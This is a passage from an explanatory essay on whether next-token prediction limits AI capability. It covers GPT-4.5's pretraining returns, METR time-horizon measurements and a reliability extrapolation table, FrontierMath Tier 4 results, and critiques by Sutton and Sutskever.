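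That is good evidence that the base model's limit can move, but the teacher's solutions added outside information. The result therefore agrees with the finding about distillation and doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough. The 2026 work on both sides starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. Whether the base model limits the final one depends on how much training on easier problems, or help from a teacher, can help the model solve harder ones.

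### GPT-4.5 and the returns to pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, came close to a public test of scaling mainly by pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that it used about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4. On the curve in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, this should lower the loss by roughly 10%. OpenAI withdrew the model fairly soon, and its leading model of early 2026 had used only about twice as much training computation as GPT-4.

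The loss may still have fallen as the scaling law predicted while each tenfold increase brought smaller gains in what users wanted. If a developer has already trained on nearly all the good books, for example, additional text may be mostly forum comments. Predicting those comments better lowers the average loss but teaches the model little medicine or mathematics.

Cost may also explain the withdrawal, since a very large model is expensive to run for every customer and a company may drop it even if it is better. GPT-4.5 was also not trained on prediction alone, because it was a chat assistant and had gone through post-training. The episode is therefore only moderate evidence that pretraining had become a worse investment than the alternatives. It does show that the model with the most pretraining was no longer automatically the one people most wanted to use.

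### What current systems can do, and how reliably

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and newer models have since appeared.

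Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The model then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections can't plausibly explain a change of that size.

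A system that succeeds half of the time is of limited use where errors have serious consequences. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about three hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Suppose the probability of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so that the odds of success fall as a power of length. A curve through those two figures gives the following estimates for higher success rates.

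| Required success rate | Longest task, in skilled human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and real failures may follow a different curve. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the same calculation makes the 99% horizon even shorter. On these assumptions, a hospital that can tolerate at most one error in a hundred would judge the system very differently from a programmer who can run the tests and try again.

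The gap between METR's 50% and 80% figures is also what one would expect if errors compound over a long task. But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so one can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from accumulated errors.

These results answer the practical form of the equal-weights objection fairly well, since systems that began with next-token prediction now do difficult and valuable work. The results don't show what prediction alone can achieve, because developers also trained these systems on outcomes and gave many of them tools, such as the ability to run code. A base model of the same size, without that training or those tools, might do far worse on its first attempt. Separating the contributions would require testing the same model before and after post-training, with and without tools, and with many attempts at each task.

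### Two criticisms from 2025

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks predicting human text is the wrong foundation. He argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that a text predictor has no real goal, because its predictions don't change the world and it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, because human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made.

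The point about goals applies more to a base model than to a system trained on rewards, which learns from how its own answers are rewarded. But most of the experiments above reward a single answer to a fixed question, which is a narrow kind of experience. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of extended interaction with an environment may be one reason current methods fail to discover new kinds of reasoning, so their results partly support Sutton.

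The stronger reply is that training on rewards requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. A model that chose tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. Programs that learned Go from scratch could begin with random moves because every game ends with a winner, but random text almost never ends in a valid proof. The failures that Zhang and colleagues report at 0.1% exposure show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Even if prediction is a poor final goal, it may be the only practical way to make the first rewards possible.

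In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever criticised what models learn from the rewards. He asked why models did so well on tests yet still went back and forth between two bugs. He suggested that developers may take ideas from the benchmarks when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but may have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100. He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

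Some evidence suggests that gains transfer beyond the training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, the advantage of using only forking tokens carried over to LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Zhang and colleagues' models extended their skill to longer problems and to a kind of story that was rare in pretraining. But programming is close to mathematics, and the transfer to the second kind of story required that 1% of pretraining first. METR's rising horizons aren't conclusive evidence of transfer either, since developers can train models on tasks much like METR's. A better test of Sutskever's claim would measure how often a system makes expensive mistakes on work that nobody has turned into a training task, such as an unfamiliar company's accounts.
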